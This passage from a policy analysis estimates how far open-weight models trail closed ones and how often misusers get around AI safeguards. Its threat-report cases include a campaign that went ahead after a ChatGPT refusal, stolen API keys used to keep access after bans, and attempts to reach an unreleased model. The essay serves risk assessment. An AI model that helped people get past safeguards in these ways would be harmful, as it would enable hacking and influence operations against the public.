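Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones, on average, between January and late May 2026. It combines many benchmarks into one index and, for each day, finds the latest date on which no closed model was clearly better than that day's best open model. An open model counts as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5 percent of simulated resamplings of the scores. Under a stricter rule that the open model's estimated score must be higher,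 the lag is six months.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why the four-month estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and closed developers sometimes hold back their best models. The second reason matters less for misuse, because most people who would misuse a model cannot access an unreleased one.

UK AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months at hacking. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from four months earlier on short tasks, and one from nearly seven months earlier in simulated networks. The institute warns that this does not predict how soon open models will match the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate of 6 to 7 months for hacking, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open model, although CAISI had put that model only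 four months behind. The choice of tests can evidently change the estimated lag by several months.

Neither organisation's figure estimates the lag in biology. Epoch AI's index measures general ability, and UK AISI says its results support conclusions only about hacking. The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI found that open models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. SaferAI did include biology tasks when it found a short lag for GLM-5.2, but these tasks do not show whether a novice could use the model's help in a laboratory.

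Even with a good estimate of how far free models lag behind closed ones in biology, we would need to know how much help a novice needs from a model to make a known weapon. Safeguards on a better closed model cannot delay that particular danger if a free model already gives that much help, and they have nothing to delay until some model does.

If hosts as well as closed developers followed a standard, people without expensive hardware might have to wait longer, until a model small enough for a consumer graphics card caught up. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that such models matched the best models from up to a year earlier. If only closed developers followed the standard, these people could still use a large open model through any host.

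### What defenders can do with the time

How much a delay helps depends on whether defenders use it to prepare. Suppose a new ability would let attackers succeed ten times a month against unprepared defenders and twice a month against prepared ones, and that preparing takes five months. If attackers get the ability immediately, they succeed 50 times before defenders are ready. If safeguards delay them by five months and defenders use that time to prepare, none of those 50 attacks succeeds. If defenders wait until the attacks begin, all 50 still succeed, five months later.

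Defenders have to deliver fixes to users as well as write them. An October 2026 report by Epoch AI describes how GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks after the fixes were public but before users had received them. It did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A published fix can show attackers where the weakness is, so publishing it can create a new risk when updates are slow.

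People also disagree about whether attackers or defenders adapt faster. The Next Web quotes Papadatos of SaferAI as saying that a ransomware group can change tactics in a week while a hospital cannot. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Both may be right, since a large software company can protect many customers at once, but a hospital with old equipment may not be able to install the update. Delay therefore helps most where a few organisations can make the fix for everyone. In biology, a few months might be enough for DNA suppliers to improve their screening, but probably not for a country to build up vaccine production.

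### What misusers have done after a refusal

Developers' threat reports describe real misusers, but each developer sees only its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) has one of the clearest accounts of what a user did after a refusal. In October 2025 a ChatGPT user whom OpenAI links to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused, and about two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign.

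The campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user's documents described a much larger operation, with hundreds of staff and with DeepSeek and Qwen models running on its own machines. This suggests that the refusal was little obstacle to a well-funded group, but it does not prove that the user switched models, because the staff could have written the plan themselves. The campaign had little effect, and the YouTube videos OpenAI found had fewer than ten views each.

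The formula leaves out one benefit of this refusal. The user kept using ChatGPT for other work, so OpenAI's investigators learned how the operation was organised. A user who moves entirely to a private copy of an open model avoids this scrutiny. If only some developers adopt a standard, the authorities could therefore end up knowing less about the people it fails to stop.

Other cases involve more than one model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes accounts that used ChatGPT for phishing and malware and also asked it about automating more of the work with DeepSeek. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that Anthropic had flagged a group that OpenAI had already disrupted. The group may have moved to Claude after OpenAI acted, or may have been using both models all along.

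The misusers in Anthropic's 2026 report (covering December 2025 to August 2026) used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case, of distillation, involved the more capable Fable or Mythos models. Strong safeguards on Fable and Mythos may have pushed misusers towards the less capable models, as Anthropic's account of its hacking cases implies. But misusers also had less opportunity to use Fable and Mythos, because Anthropic released Fable 5 only in June 2026 and restricted access to Mythos.

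A banned user can keep using the same model by stealing an API key, the code that lets a paying customer's software use the model. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen keys. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A realistic value of s has to include people who return to the same model through somebody else's account.

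The demand for these keys suggests that open models can't yet fully replace closed ones for hackers. One Russian-speaking group attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, without success. It would have had little reason to try if it could download something just as good. But stolen keys also give criminals free computing power and make their attacks look like the key owner's work, so some demand would remain even if open models caught up.

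### Why nobody can yet put a number on switching

However many cases Anthropic records, it cannot count people who never used Claude or see what a person does after leaving it. In a separate study, Anthropic reports 13,873 observations of malicious activity. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, notes that the study covered 832 accounts and that skilled attackers may have chosen open models or other providers to avoid being watched.

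Threat reports also miss people who ask one dangerous question, get a refusal and give up, because a group that keeps trying makes a more notable case study. The reports may therefore make switching look more common than it is among all would-be misusers, although they also miss people who switched successfully and left no trace.

Evidence about biology is especially scarce. WDBO reports that someone asked Claude to help make a virus more harmful. To estimate s, researchers would need to know whether that person then tried another model and got useful help, which they cannot learn from Claude's records alone.

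The best-documented case of a user switching models after a refusal involved a defender, Hugging Face. It shows how quickly a skilled organisation can change models, but provides little evidence about an amateur working alone.

Researchers could measure part of the problem by giving volunteers of differing skill a harmless task that one model has been set up to refuse, then recording how many find another model that will do it and how long they take. Developers and hosts could also compare the accounts they ban and count how many of the same people reappear elsewhere. Both methods would be better than guessing, but neither would show what happens on private machines.

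### Who gives up and who carries on

A partially adopted standard is most likely to stop people who are impulsive or know little about AI. They tend to use a familiar service, may take a refusal as final, and usually lack the hardware and skill to run a large model themselves. This is an inference from how switching works, and there is little direct evidence for it. A lack of resources is also becoming less of an obstacle, as shown by the hacktivist case Anthropic described, in which one person with stolen keys ran a campaign that would once have needed a skilled team.

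Unskilled people can try to buy access instead, but they risk being cheated. Anthropic found a group that sold cheap access to Claude, secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their account details. An organised group is better able to avoid such scams or run its own model.

States and organised criminals are the least likely to be stopped. Suppose that 80 of the 100 misusers are casual, with s at 0.2, and 20 are organised, with s at 0.95, while c and e are still 0.8 and 0.9 for both groups. The standard then prevents about 47 of the 100 misuses, of which fewer than one is by an organised group. If each organised misuse does 50 times as much harm as a casual one, the standard prevents only about 8 percent of the harm.

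Biology differs because turning a model's advice into a weapon would take weeks of laboratory work. An impulsive person would probably not finish, with or without a model, and a state with its own weapons scientists needs a model less. A partial standard matters most for determined people who have some scientific training but know little about AI. Whether it stops them depends mainly on how easily they can find an unfiltered model that gives the same help.
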